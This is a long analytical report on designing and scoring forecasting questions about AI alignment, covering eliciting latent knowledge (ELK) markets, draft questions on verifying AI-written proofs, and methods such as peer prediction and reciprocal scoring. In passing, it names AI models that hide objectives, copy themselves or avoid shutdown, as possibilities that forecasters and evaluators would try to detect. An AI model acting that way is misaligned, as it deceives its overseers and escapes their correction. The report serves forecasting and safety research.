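Jacob Pfau, then a PhD student at New York University, created the Manifold market *Will Jacob Pfau think that the Eliciting Latent Knowledge research program has…* (2022). Traders bet on whether he would decide by 20 October 2026 that work on Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) had produced an important result. Unless the answer was obvious, he would probably ask researchers such as Christiano for advice before deciding himself.

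Pfau said, for example, that he would very likely resolve the question Yes if a refinement of an existing proposal turned out to solve ELK. Merely beating existing methods on a benchmark he was building would very likely not be enough. Much of the plausible progress, such as a method that usually works but comes with no guarantee, lies between these two cases. He would also resolve the question No if solving ELK came to seem much less important than it had in 2022. Traders therefore had to predict changes in Pfau's views as well as progress in the research.

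The price was 66% when Manifold listed 12 traders and 31% when it listed 14. With so few traders, one or two could have caused most of the fall.

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who also ran a market on the worst-case version of ELK, wrote more detailed criteria for Manifold's *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026 (according to me)?*. The question would resolve No if any of the following happened:

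- Somebody solved worst-case ELK in a way that was fairly easy to put into practice.
- Somebody showed conclusively that ELK would be easy in practice, or unnecessary, up to at least superhuman AI.
- Researchers found that a much simpler problem was the one that mattered for alignment, and moved to it.

Evidence that eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) was easy in current models would not be enough without a strong reason to expect the same of much more powerful ones. A solution that required too many resources to use would not be enough either. These rules address likely disputes in advance and separate success on stand-in tasks from success on the target.

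A trader still found a gap and asked what would happen if ELK remained unsolved but Gao no longer thought it crucial. Gao answered that he would resolve the question No, although he would need strong evidence and would defer to people who still thought ELK mattered. A No resolution could therefore mean either that researchers had solved ELK or that Gao no longer thought it crucial, and these have very different implications for anyone deciding whether to trust a model.

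Before the deadline, Gao's market stood at 74% with 30 traders. Pfau's 31% and Gao's 74% both look pessimistic, but they measure different things. Both questions could resolve Yes if researchers made important progress without solving the problem.

### A market on what Anthropic will say

Anthropic once described three scenarios for how hard alignment is. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but enough scientific work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable, so nobody should develop very advanced AI.

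Manifold's *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?* concerns whether the company will endorse the optimistic, intermediate or pessimistic scenario in its first confident official statement on the matter. Traders gave the three scenarios 11%, 56% and 4%, and put the chance of no such statement before 2030 at 29%. If Anthropic does make one by then, these prices imply a 79% chance that it will choose the intermediate scenario. Only seven people had traded, though, and a later copy on Manifold had the same prices and number of traders.

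Under the market's terms, Anthropic doesn't have to use the names of the scenarios, but its statement must express the equivalent of more than 80% confidence in one of them. Statements by individual employees don't count unless they are speaking for the company, which excludes *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, in which an Anthropic researcher argues for taking the harder scenarios seriously. The market's creator promised not to bet because the decision on how to resolve it might be subjective.

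The main weakness is that Anthropic has an interest in its own answer, since endorsing the pessimistic scenario would amount to admitting that it should stop building its most advanced products. The 4% therefore combines the chance that alignment is that hard with the chance that Anthropic would reach this conclusion and say so. The confidence requirement is another weakness, because Anthropic could honestly give the three scenarios 20%, 50% and 30% and publish those numbers every year without ever resolving the question.

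### Recurring faults

Vague terms are the easiest problem to fix, but precise wording often narrows the question. Arb asks how many laboratories will have let the Alignment Research Center's evaluators examine a model before its commercial release, and marks the question as possibly unresolvable. It then asks how many will *publicly be known* to have done so, and marks that version as suitable for a tournament. Anyone can answer the second version from public records, but it leaves out secret evaluations.

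A precise definition can also miss what people meant. Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and part of the discussion concerned the contest's "hardest problem". A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* pointed out that the hardest problem for people could still have a one-line proof for a machine with the right tool.

Benchmarks cause problems for forecasting questions when models reach the maximum score or when somebody finds mistakes in the answers, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. Arb also warns that test questions may have leaked into a model's training data. A forecasting question about a benchmark should name the version, set a threshold below 100%, and state what happens if the benchmark's owner corrects the answers. Using new test questions that the developer hasn't seen reduces the risk of leaks.

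If a question depends on an interested party's statement, that party can settle it just by making the statement. Metaculus forecasters give a 1% chance that OpenAI will announce by 30 June 2027 that it has solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI could announce this mistakenly, or solve the problem without announcing it. An outside evaluator with access to the evidence would be a better source for settling the question.

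The hardest fault to fix in a forecasting question is reliance on a proxy that can come true even if the thing it stands for does not. Traders on Manifold estimated that if no AI takeoff (a rapid rise in AI's abilities) happens before 2030, there is a 34% chance that most AI researchers will believe alignment is solved. Their estimate is 52% if no takeoff happens before 2050. Even a perfect forecast of that belief would not show whether the researchers were right. One remedy is to add a question whose answer would differ if they were wrong, such as whether evaluators later found a hidden objective in a model that its developer had declared safe.

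### Are good questions scarcer than good answers?

Wentworth argues that a shortage of relevant questions limits the usefulness of prediction markets for alignment. When he looked through Manifold in 2022, nearly all the questions related to alignment were about how soon AI would reach various capabilities, which did little to help him decide what to work on. He wanted to know which recent papers would prove correct and valuable, or whether a line of theory would ever apply to real systems. He advised question writers to imagine an alignment researcher's day in detail and ask which predictions would change what the researcher did.

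This explains why markets like Pfau's depend on one person's opinion. Wentworth suggested that researchers promise to give their best answers to questions such as "How will I rank the importance of X in three years?" A user called tailcalled acted on the idea by creating a series of markets, which Pfau says inspired his. An accurate forecast of what a researcher will think in four years could help him a lot in choosing a project today, but it is much less useful to someone who doesn't know or trust him.

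A commenter replied that alignment needs markets with enough real money and traders for expert forecasters to make a living. Another answered that American law prohibited most such markets. A third pointed to criticism of Metaculus's accuracy. Wentworth accepted that answers might later become the main limit, but thought that questions were the limit at the time. One of Manifold's staff defended the questions about AI's progress, saying they could make the public aware of it. Wentworth doubted this, because most people pay no attention to prediction markets.

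The ELK markets suggest that the limits occur together. Both markets were on a problem that alignment researchers cared about, but one attracted 14 traders and the other 30. A relevant question with hardly any traders doesn't produce a reliable forecast, and specialised questions are likely to attract fewer traders than questions about the next famous model.

*Conditional trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, provides better evidence for Wentworth's view. The researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and wrote 75 questions whose answers would change their beliefs about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would affect their forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100. On average, the new questions that resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two platforms. The group was small, and the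 platforms' users had not chosen their questions to be informative about extinction. But the size of the difference suggests that careful interviews can find questthat ordinary users don't think to ask.

### Choosing questions by how far they would move beliefs

A question's value depends on how likely each answer is and how much each would change a person's mind. Suppose a developer gives a probability *p* that elicitation will be reliable enough for some use in 2030. She thinks a question has a chance *c* of resolving Yes, and her probability would become *p*₁ after Yes and *p*₀ after No. Learning the answer would improve her expected Brier score by

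*V* = *c*(1 − *c*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

If an oracle told her what will happen in 2030, the improvement would be *p*(1 − *p*), so dividing *V* by this gives the question's value as a share of the most she could learn. With *p* = 0.4, three questions might compare as follows:

| Question | *c* | *p*₁ | *p*₀ | Share of the oracle's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an elicitation method pass a demanding trial on a commercial model? | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 17% |
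| Will a model get 100% on TruthfulQA? | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.2% |
| Will somebody prove that a practical method solves worst-case ELK? | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.3% |

The proof would change her mind the most, but it is so unlikely that she shouldn't expect to learn much by waiting for it. She can learn more from a trial whose result is uncertain and would shift her view either way.

#### Questions that would bring people together

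When two people disagree, the best question may be one whose answer would narrow the gap between their estimates. Suppose Anna gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and Ben gives it 1%. Anna would move to 35% if evaluators found certain dangerous capabilities in AI and to 10% if they didn't, and she puts the chance of finding them at 40%. Ben would move to 5.5% if they were found and to 0.5% if they weren't, and he puts the chance at 10%. If the real chance of finding them is 25%, midway between the two estimates, the gap will average 14.5 points after the question is settled, down from 19.

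The gap between Anna and Ben shrinks because they expect different answers. If they agreed on the chance of a finding, and that chance was correct, the average gap afterwards would still be 19 points. People who disagree about the distant future therefore have to find something nearer that they also disagree about.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such questions in an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and proposed questions whose answers would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.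 Most of these questions would resolve by 2030.

The two groups' estimates barely converged. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and many participants attributed their changes of mind to something other than the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

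One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute calculated that, for the median pair of participants, one of the top questions would close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or about 5%. That share is small, but the Institute points out that people would probably disagree less already if a single question could be expected to settle a large disagreement. The study found a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as an oracle for at least half of each group.

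The questions that would most affect concerned participants tended to be about alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many of its capabilities seemed unlikely to change many minds. A question about whether their peers would change their minds was highly informative for both groups, which suggests that people's views on AI risk depend partly on the views of people around them.

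These figures rely on people's predictions of how they would react, and people may react differently once they learn the answer. The study also didn't measure how the questions were related. If METR finds that AI seeks power, other dangerous capabilities become more likely too, so ten questions that would each close 5% of the gap probably wouldn't close half of it together.

Even the question about dangerous capabilities had unclear terms. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's report, a reader asked whether a system would qualify if its surviving copies could replace any that people shut down, or only if it could break into secure private computing clusters. The reader thought the second was much harder. Forecasters who read the question differently could give very different probabilities even if they had the same expectations about AI.

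*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests a way to locate such differences. One person breaks a forecast into smaller questions, and another enters their own probabilities and checks whether the result matches what they believe. If it doesn't, the breakdown may be missing something, and correcting someone else's breakdown is usually easier than inventing one.

### Three draft questions

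The following questions are illustrations. No platform has posted them, and each would need an organiser and money.

#### The cost of checking

> An organiser draws 30 manuscripts at random from those in OpenAI's October 2026 release that have no complete Lean proof on 1 January 2027. Two specialists without ties to OpenAI referee each manuscript separately. They log their hours until they accept the proof, find an error they cannot repair, or reach 100 hours. Will the median of the 60 logged times exceed 40 hours? The question will be settled by a log that the organiser publishes by 31 December 2027. Referees may use AI tools, and time spent using them counts. They judge the version available on 1 January 2027, even if OpenAI later corrects or withdraws it. A proof that needs an unstated and unproved assumption contains an error. The question is void if the log has fewer than 50 times.

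The rule about assumptions matters because people can easily stop checking too soon. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) describes an AI-assisted attempt on the ten First Proof problems that produced a draft for each in under two hours. All ten were at first considered solved, but over about 55 hours the team reclassified the results as proved, conditional or partial.

If the referees averaged 40 hours each, they would need 2,400 hours in total, more than a year of full-time work for one person. The median could still be misleading. If 31 referees finished in 10 hours and the other 29 gave up at 100, the median would be 10 and the question would resolve No, although nearly half of the attempts had failed. It would be more informative to ask forecasters what share of attempts will finish within 10, 40 and 100 hours.

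The question also doesn't account for how often the referees are wrong, and hurried referees would make checking seem to take less effort than it does. The organiser could measure the referees' error rate by planting errors for them to find, though this would take some extra work.

#### Elicitation at production scale

> By 31 December 2028, will an outside evaluator report that one elicitation method, with the same settings throughout, has passed versions of all three challenges by Canavan and colleagues on a model that its developer sells to the public? The method may use correct labels only for easier tasks. It must choose the correct mathematics solution at least 90% of the time when the prompt reports a professor's agreement with a randomly chosen one. It must also rank safe command sequences above malicious ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95 after training on data that is 99% safe.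 Finally, it must reach a relative confidence of at least 90% on a mixture of mathematics and political opinions. The evaluator must write new test items and hide the answers from the developer. The evaluator's public report settles the question, and a developer's own report does not count. If no evaluator reports an attempt, the question is void.

The question requires a commercial model because a method that had worked on small models produced no clear improvement in Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4. It requires an outside evaluator so that a developer can't resolve the question by announcing its own success.

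The rule that voids the question introduces a bias, because developers might invite an evaluator only when they expected to pass. Without that rule, "No" could mean either that every method had failed or that nobody had tried. Requiring developers to register each attempt in advance and publish the result would help.

The test may also become too easy. By 2028, a model might pass just by answering direct questions about school mathematics and malware, in which case passing would not be evidence that the method works. The evaluator should therefore also ask the model directly, and use harder items if it passes that way. Even the harder version would still be a stand-in task.

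#### Outputs that people verify later

> An organiser draws 100 main results at random from those in OpenAI's October 2026 release that have no complete Lean proof on 1 January 2027. Of the results settled by 31 December 2029, will at least 90% be true as stated on 1 January 2027? A result is settled if Lean's kernel accepts a proof or disproof of it and two mathematicians outside OpenAI confirm that the formal statement matches the original. A proof by a different argument counts, but a result proved only with an extra assumption remains unsettled. The question resolves using the organiser's public list, which links to each Lean file. It is void if fewer than 30 results are settled.

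A forecasting question about a list of results must have an uncertain answer. The ten advances that OpenAI published in August, which include an improved limit on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions, would be a poor choice because they already came with Lean proofs.

Because a different argument for the same conclusion can settle this question, it tests whether the model's conclusions are true. Forecasters would need a separate question to test whether its proofs are sound.

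The greatest weakness is that true results may be easier to settle than false ones. Finding an error in a proof doesn't show that the theorem is false, and a counterexample can be very hard to find. Suppose 80 of the 100 results are true and 20 are false. If people prove 50 of the true ones but disprove only five of the false ones, 91% of the settled results will be true, and the question will resolve Yes even though the share for the whole sample is 80%. OpenAI could add to the bias by formalising the results it was most confident about.

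The organiser could reduce the bias by choosing 20 of the 100 results at random and paying mathematicians to work on those first. If they settled 15 and found 14 true, the share of true results among the 20 would be between 70% and 95%. That range is wide, but it doesn't depend on which results people found easiest to settle.

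## Scoring forecasts when no answer can be checked

The Brier score requires a known outcome, which some questions will never have. If reviewers had a week to examine a safety study, nobody can observe how many more errors they would have caught in a month. Other outcomes arrive so late that rewards for accuracy lose most of their value. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that only 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known outcomes at the time of the review. At 5% interest, a $100 prize paid in 30 years is worth about $23 today, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction.

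Counting a proof as sound if nobody has found an error by the deadline would give forecasters the wrong incentive. If 20% of a set of proofs are faulty but people find errors in only a quarter of those, a forecaster who knew the true figure would still get her best score by forecasting 5%.

Ordinary scoring can still work when checking is possible but expensive. Suppose forecasters give a probability of error for each of 400 proofs, but the organiser can referee only 20. After the forecasts are in, the organiser picks 20 proofs at random and scores only the forecasts for those. Because forecasters don't know which proofs will be picked, they do best by giving their honest probability for all 400. The methods below are for questions where not even a small sample of answers can be checked.

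### A panel of judges

The simplest substitute for an outcome is the verdict of people the forecasters trust. In 2019 a group called Parallel Forecast set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council to provide such verdicts to any forecasting project. Its members were volunteers with technical expertise in AI.

One of the council's purposes was to settle questions about tests that nobody runs. Suppose someone in 2000 predicted that by 2020 a program could learn to play the board game Othello better than any person, purely by playing against itself. The methods behind AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, could very probably do this. But if nobody builds the program, the forecast counts as wrong. The council could instead decide whether it was at least 95% confident that somebody could have built it. It also offered to compare benchmarks, interpret vague terms and judge how promising a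 line of research looked.

The organisers wanted at least five members, who would decide by majority vote without having to give reasons. The organisers expected each batch of questions to take a member five to nine hours. That is enough time to decide whether two benchmarks are comparable, but not to check a proof that needs 150 hours of refereeing.

The council launched as a beta version, with a first round planned to last about a year. It is unclear how many verdicts it delivered, and in 2023 Arb Research again proposed panels of this kind for its own questions. The council therefore offers little evidence about how reliable such panels are.

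A panel's mistakes also change what forecasters have an incentive to say. If a forecaster gives a statement a probability *p* of being true, and the panel gets any question wrong with probability *e*, her best forecast is

*f* = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*.

With *p* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.1, she should say 86%. An organiser who knew *e* could work backwards to her real belief, but the error rate is hard to measure on questions that nobody can check. He could put the same questions to two separate panels, but their disagreements would give only a lower limit on *e*.

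### Peer prediction

Judges also need a reason to read carefully and say what they think. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed paying each reviewer according to what another reviewer reports.

Paying referees only for agreeing with each other would encourage some of them to lie. Suppose half of an AI's proofs are sound, and that a sound proof convinces a referee 85% of the time and a flawed one 45% of the time. Miller and colleagues use these numbers for products of high and low quality. A referee who finds a proof unconvincing should conclude that it is probably flawed. But there is still a 54% chance that the next referee will be convinced, so she can expect to earn more by saying that she was convinced.

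Peer prediction avoids this in three steps:

1. The referee reports whether the proof convinced her.
2. The organiser uses her report to calculate the chance that another referee will be convinced. It is 71% if she says yes and 54% if she says no.
3. Her score is the logarithm of the probability that this calculation gave to the other referee's actual report.

If the proof did not convince her, her expected scores are:

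- for saying so, 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69;
- for pretending that it did, 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75.

A referee does better by being honest and doesn't have to calculate anything herself. The organiser can add a constant to every score so that referees receive money instead of losing it.

Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no referee can gain by changing strategy alone, but it isn't the only one. If every referee says "convincing" without reading, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, well above the honest average of −0.63. Later researchers found ways to make this kind of collusion less rewarding, usually by comparing reports on many similar tasks.

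Getting referees to do the work can also be expensive. In this example, an honest referee who reads the proof raises her expected score by only about 0.024 over saying "convincing" without reading it. If reading takes $600 worth of her time, each point must pay at least $25,000 to make reading worthwhile. Her payment would then vary by about $22,000 depending on what one other person said.

The method also requires the organiser to know how often sound work convinces people and how often flawed work does, and the referees must accept those rates. A website with millions of product reviews can estimate them from past data. That would be much harder for a new kind of AI output, especially if nobody can tell which past examples were sound.

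### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec published a method that does not require the organiser to know these probabilities. With his Bayesian truth serum, each expert answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. An answer's information score is

ln(share who gave the answer / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean.

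Suppose an organiser asks a large group of experts whether a certain elicitation method makes a model report what it knows, and also asks them to predict what share of the group will give each answer. If 30% answer yes and the average prediction was 20%, each expert who answered yes scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. The other 70% answered no, against an average prediction of 80%, so each of them scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. Experts who answered yes score higher, even though most experts answered no, because yes was more common than the group predicted.

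Rewarding surprisingly common answers works because people's own opinions affect what they expect others to think. In the example with the proofs, a convinced referee expects 71% of her colleagues to be convinced, while an unconvinced one expects 54%. The group's average prediction will fall between these figures. The convinced referee therefore expects "convincing" to be more common than the group predicts, and the unconvinced referee expects the same of "unconvincing", so each expects to earn more by telling the truth.

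Experts also receive a prediction score, which gives them a reason to predict carefully. For each answer, the organiser multiplies the actual share by ln(predicted share / actual share), then adds up the results. A perfect prediction scores zero. An expert who predicted 20% yes when 30% said yes scores 0.3 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.7 ln(0.8/0.7), or about −0.03.

Prelec's argument assumes that respondents start from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. That is doubtful for AI, where sceptics and worried researchers have disagreed for years. The method also works best with many respondents. In a group of ten, one person switching from no to yes raises the share answering yes from 30% to 40% and the score for yes from 0.41 to 0.69. Other researchers have adapted the idea to smaller groups.

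*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes experiments in which people said whether they recognised brand names, scientific terms and similar items, a third of which did not exist. People who claimed to recognise the invented items received heavy penalties, and paying participants by their scores made them more truthful. This is good evidence that the serum can discourage bluffing. But people generally know whether they have heard of a brand, while an expert can be honest about an AI safety argument and still misjudge it.

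### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasters can also earn rewards for predicting one another's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method in which an organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person tries to predict the other team's median forecast, and earns more the closer they get.

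*Mantic Monday 11/15*, a commentary on the method, explains why it might produce accurate forecasts. If everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

Forecasters could also agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If the prize depends only on agreement, none of them gains by abandoning a shared answer of zero. Forecasters no longer gain from lazy answers if everyone knows that at least one person always does the serious modelling, and if everyone who does it reaches the same estimate.

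Reciprocal scoring can also discourage forecasters from using private information. Suppose a forecaster has read a useful article in a language that few people know. To score well, she should ignore it if the other team won't find it. If that team has 50 members, each with an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, so she should use it. But if she works for an AI company and knows about an unpublished failure, outsiders may be unable to find out about it, however many there are. Reciprocal scoring would then reward her for leaving the failure out of her forecast, even though it is the most important thing she knows.

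#### Two trials

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that would resolve within a month, on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first could win prizes for accurate forecasts, the second for forecasts close to those of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the groups' medians were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. People rewarded for matching the superforecasters were therefore about as accurate as people rewarded for accuracy, and both did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which accounted for each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

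This trial was an easier case than a question that never resolves, because the superforecasters could win prizes for predicting the actual outcomes. Participants who predicted the superforecasters were predicting people with a direct reason to be accurate. On a question that never resolves, both teams would be predicting each other.

The second trial came closer to that situation. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Asking about immediate adoption matters because a severe outbreak makes a mask rule more likely. If asked about deaths in a year when the government happened to require masks, forecasters might therefore have given a higher number.

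The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the low place of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But it found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the most effective single policy.

The forecasts of total deaths were much too low despite the agreement. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, while the actual number was almost 379,000. That number was close to the forecasters' 75th percentile, so they had considered it fairly plausible. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. These forecasts were the only numbers in the trial that anyone could check directly, and the method could not have revealed the error without the official count.

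After the tournament, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest using reciprocal scoring for long-range risks and for judging which forecasting questions are most informative.

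### Markets that resolve themselves

A prediction market normally pays traders when the outcome is known. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that pays them according to the last forecast:

1. Forecasters take part one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and states a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
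3. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. The organiser scores everyone else by how far they moved the market towards the final forecast.

If the previous probability was *q*₀, a forecaster changes it to *q*₁, and the final forecast is *r*, her score is

*r* ln(*q*₁/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)].

Suppose she raises the probability from 40% to 60%. If the market ends at 80%, she earns 0.24. If it ends at 30%, she loses 0.16.

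The last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts and has some evidence of his own, so his forecast is the best available substitute for the truth. An earlier forecaster might try to mislead him, because she can earn more if the market ends at a confident answer that matches hers. The forecasters just before him therefore receive a flat fee. Those whose pay depends on the last forecast acted early enough for later evidence to outweigh a misleading report. The market closes at a random time, so nobody knows in advance who will receive the fee.

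Srinivasan and colleagues calculate how many later forecasters are enough. Let *η* be the lowest probability of any piece of evidence that a forecaster might see, given the true answer. Let *δ* measure how well the evidence distinguishes yes from no, where 0 means not at all. If the last forecaster has *k* independent pieces of evidence that an earlier forecaster couldn't see, she should expect his forecast to differ from her honest belief by at most

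¼[(1 − *η*)/*η* − *η*/(1 − *η*)](1 − *δ*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

For referees who find sound proofs convincing 85% of the time and flawed ones 45% of the time, *η* is 0.15 and *δ* is about 0.094. Guaranteeing a difference of at most one percentage point then takes 50 later forecasters. Fewer might be enough in practice, since the formula gives an upper limit, but neither of the markets on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) had as many as 50 traders.

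Self-resolving markets have one clear advantage over basic peer prediction. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, the scored forecasters earn nothing because nobody has improved on it, whereas honest forecasters can expect to earn something.

The design still relies on strong assumptions. Forecasters must start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly about one another's forecasts and have evidence that is independent given the true answer. Two people who have read the same misleading article violate the last condition. The paper proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium under these assumptions and calls for experiments to test how well the market works with real people. Srinivasan and colleagues note that tests of related methods have had mixed results.

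### When the experts share a mistake

Peer prediction, the truth serum, reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets all reward people for honest reports, but they can't be used to check whether an honest report is true. If most experts make the same mistake, their reports agree with one another and the scores don't reveal the mistake.

Suppose someone had used the truth serum in 1885 to ask mathematicians whether Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was sound. If 97% had said yes and the average prediction for yes had been 95%, each yes would have scored 0.02. The 3% who said no, against a prediction of 5%, would each have scored −0.51. In a self-resolving market, the last forecaster would probably have believed the proof too.

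Experts who share a misconception can predict one another very well. Methods that look for consistency in a model's answers have the same weakness. For example, internal coherence maximization can settle on labels that all follow Alice's opinion.

Letting forecasters share their reasons helps correct mistakes that people recognise once somebody points them out, like the flaw in Kempe's proof. But sharing reasons can also spread a mistake, and it makes the forecasters' evidence less independent.

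### Choosing a method

The best choice depends on what makes the question hard to resolve and who is available to answer it:

| Question | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 400 AI-written proofs contain an error? | Ordinary scoring of a random sample | Specialists can check some of them |
| Could an elicitation method have passed a test that nobody ran? | Panel of judges | Experts can judge a hypothetical test from similar ones |
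| Do thousands of similar code changes look sound to reviewers? | Peer prediction | Past reviews supply the necessary probabilities |
| Do alignment researchers privately find a company's safety argument convincing? | Bayesian truth serum | The question is about opinions, and there are many respondents |
| How much would mandatory audits reduce undetected errors by 2040? | Reciprocal scoring | Nobody can observe both alternatives, but proven forecasters can estimate them |
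| Is a particular model pursuing a hidden objective? | Self-resolving market, after successful trials | Many people may each hold different evidence |

A prediction market on the hidden objective would be useful only if the people with evidence could take part. If only the developer's staff had seen the relevant tests, a market of outsiders could produce a confident forecast without that evidence.

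An organiser can test a scoring method by including some questions whose answers are known but hidden from the forecasters. Suppose 40 forecasters estimate the chance of error in each of 100 AI-written proofs, and the organiser has reliable verdicts on 20 of them. The organiser could rank the forecasters by reciprocal scoring on all 100 proofs and by Brier score on those 20. If the forecasters who best predicted one another's forecasts were no more accurate than the rest on the 20, the organiser would have little reason to trust their forecasts for the other 80.

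## Gathering expert views on platforms and panels

There are four main places to look for forecasts about verifying and eliciting AI outputs. Metaculus and Manifold are open to everybody. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends new questions to the same specialists about once a month.

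| Source | Who answers | Combined result | What earns a reward | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Anyone with an account | An aggregate of the individual forecasts | Accuracy, with prize money in some tournaments | Optional comments |
| Manifold | Anyone who wants to trade | The market price | Trading profit, usually in play money | Optional comments |
| LEAP | Invited experts, superforecasters and members of the public | Usually the median | Taking part, and accuracy on questions that resolve | Given with the forecasts |
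| AI Impacts | Published AI researchers | Medians, averages and shares of respondents | Taking part | Few, since most answers are numbers or multiple choice |

A researcher can post an obscure question on Manifold in minutes, but it may attract few traders, as the ELK markets did. AI Impacts gets thousands of survey answers, so it can estimate precisely what researchers believe. But respondents earn the same whether or not their answers are accurate, so they have no financial reason to look anything up.

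LEAP suits this subject best, because its organisers collect reasons and question the same people repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that repeated answers may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

LEAP's weak point is recruitment. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. The organisers listed about 4,000 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, of whom 280 completed at least one survey. They weight the answers to correct for differences between those who responded and those who didn't. If 30% of the people on a list work at top laboratories but only 10% of the respondents do, each respondent from a top laboratory counts three times.

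The weights made little difference to LEAP's results, but they can correct only for things the organisers recorded, such as age, experience and employer. If people who have struggled to check AI's work are more likely to answer, a survey on checking will still overstate the difficulty.

### The nearest published forecasts

None of the panel and survey forecasts below is directly about elicitation. Manifold's two ELK markets come closer, but each depends on one researcher's opinion.

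The most relevant survey question appears in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, though not all of them saw every question. It asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. Only 20% of those who answered thought this more likely than not.

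The respondents were pessimistic about something narrower than knowledge elicitation, since a model could truthfully report that the diamond is gone without being able to explain how it worked this out. They also answered before developers released models that write out long chains of reasoning. These chains could make true reasons easier to find, but OpenAI's findings about GPT-6 Astra give reason not to assume they are complete. The original difficulty also remains, because somebody in 2028 will have to decide whether an explanation matches what happened inside the model.

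LEAP's closest questions to this topic are about the consequences of unsafe AI. In a survey from 19 May to 10 June, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. A government might restrict a release because tests had shown a danger or because nobody could test for one, so the outcome would reveal little about whether AI outputs can be checked.

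The same question shows how much depends on the exact terms. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

Metaculus's question series The Future of AI draws on Arb Research's list and covers subjects including frontier models, the laboratories' safety teams and the EU's AI Act. The questions are useful because their outcomes are public. But a forecast of a safety team's size, for example, would be weak evidence about whether the team's methods work.

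#### Asking what the panel will think

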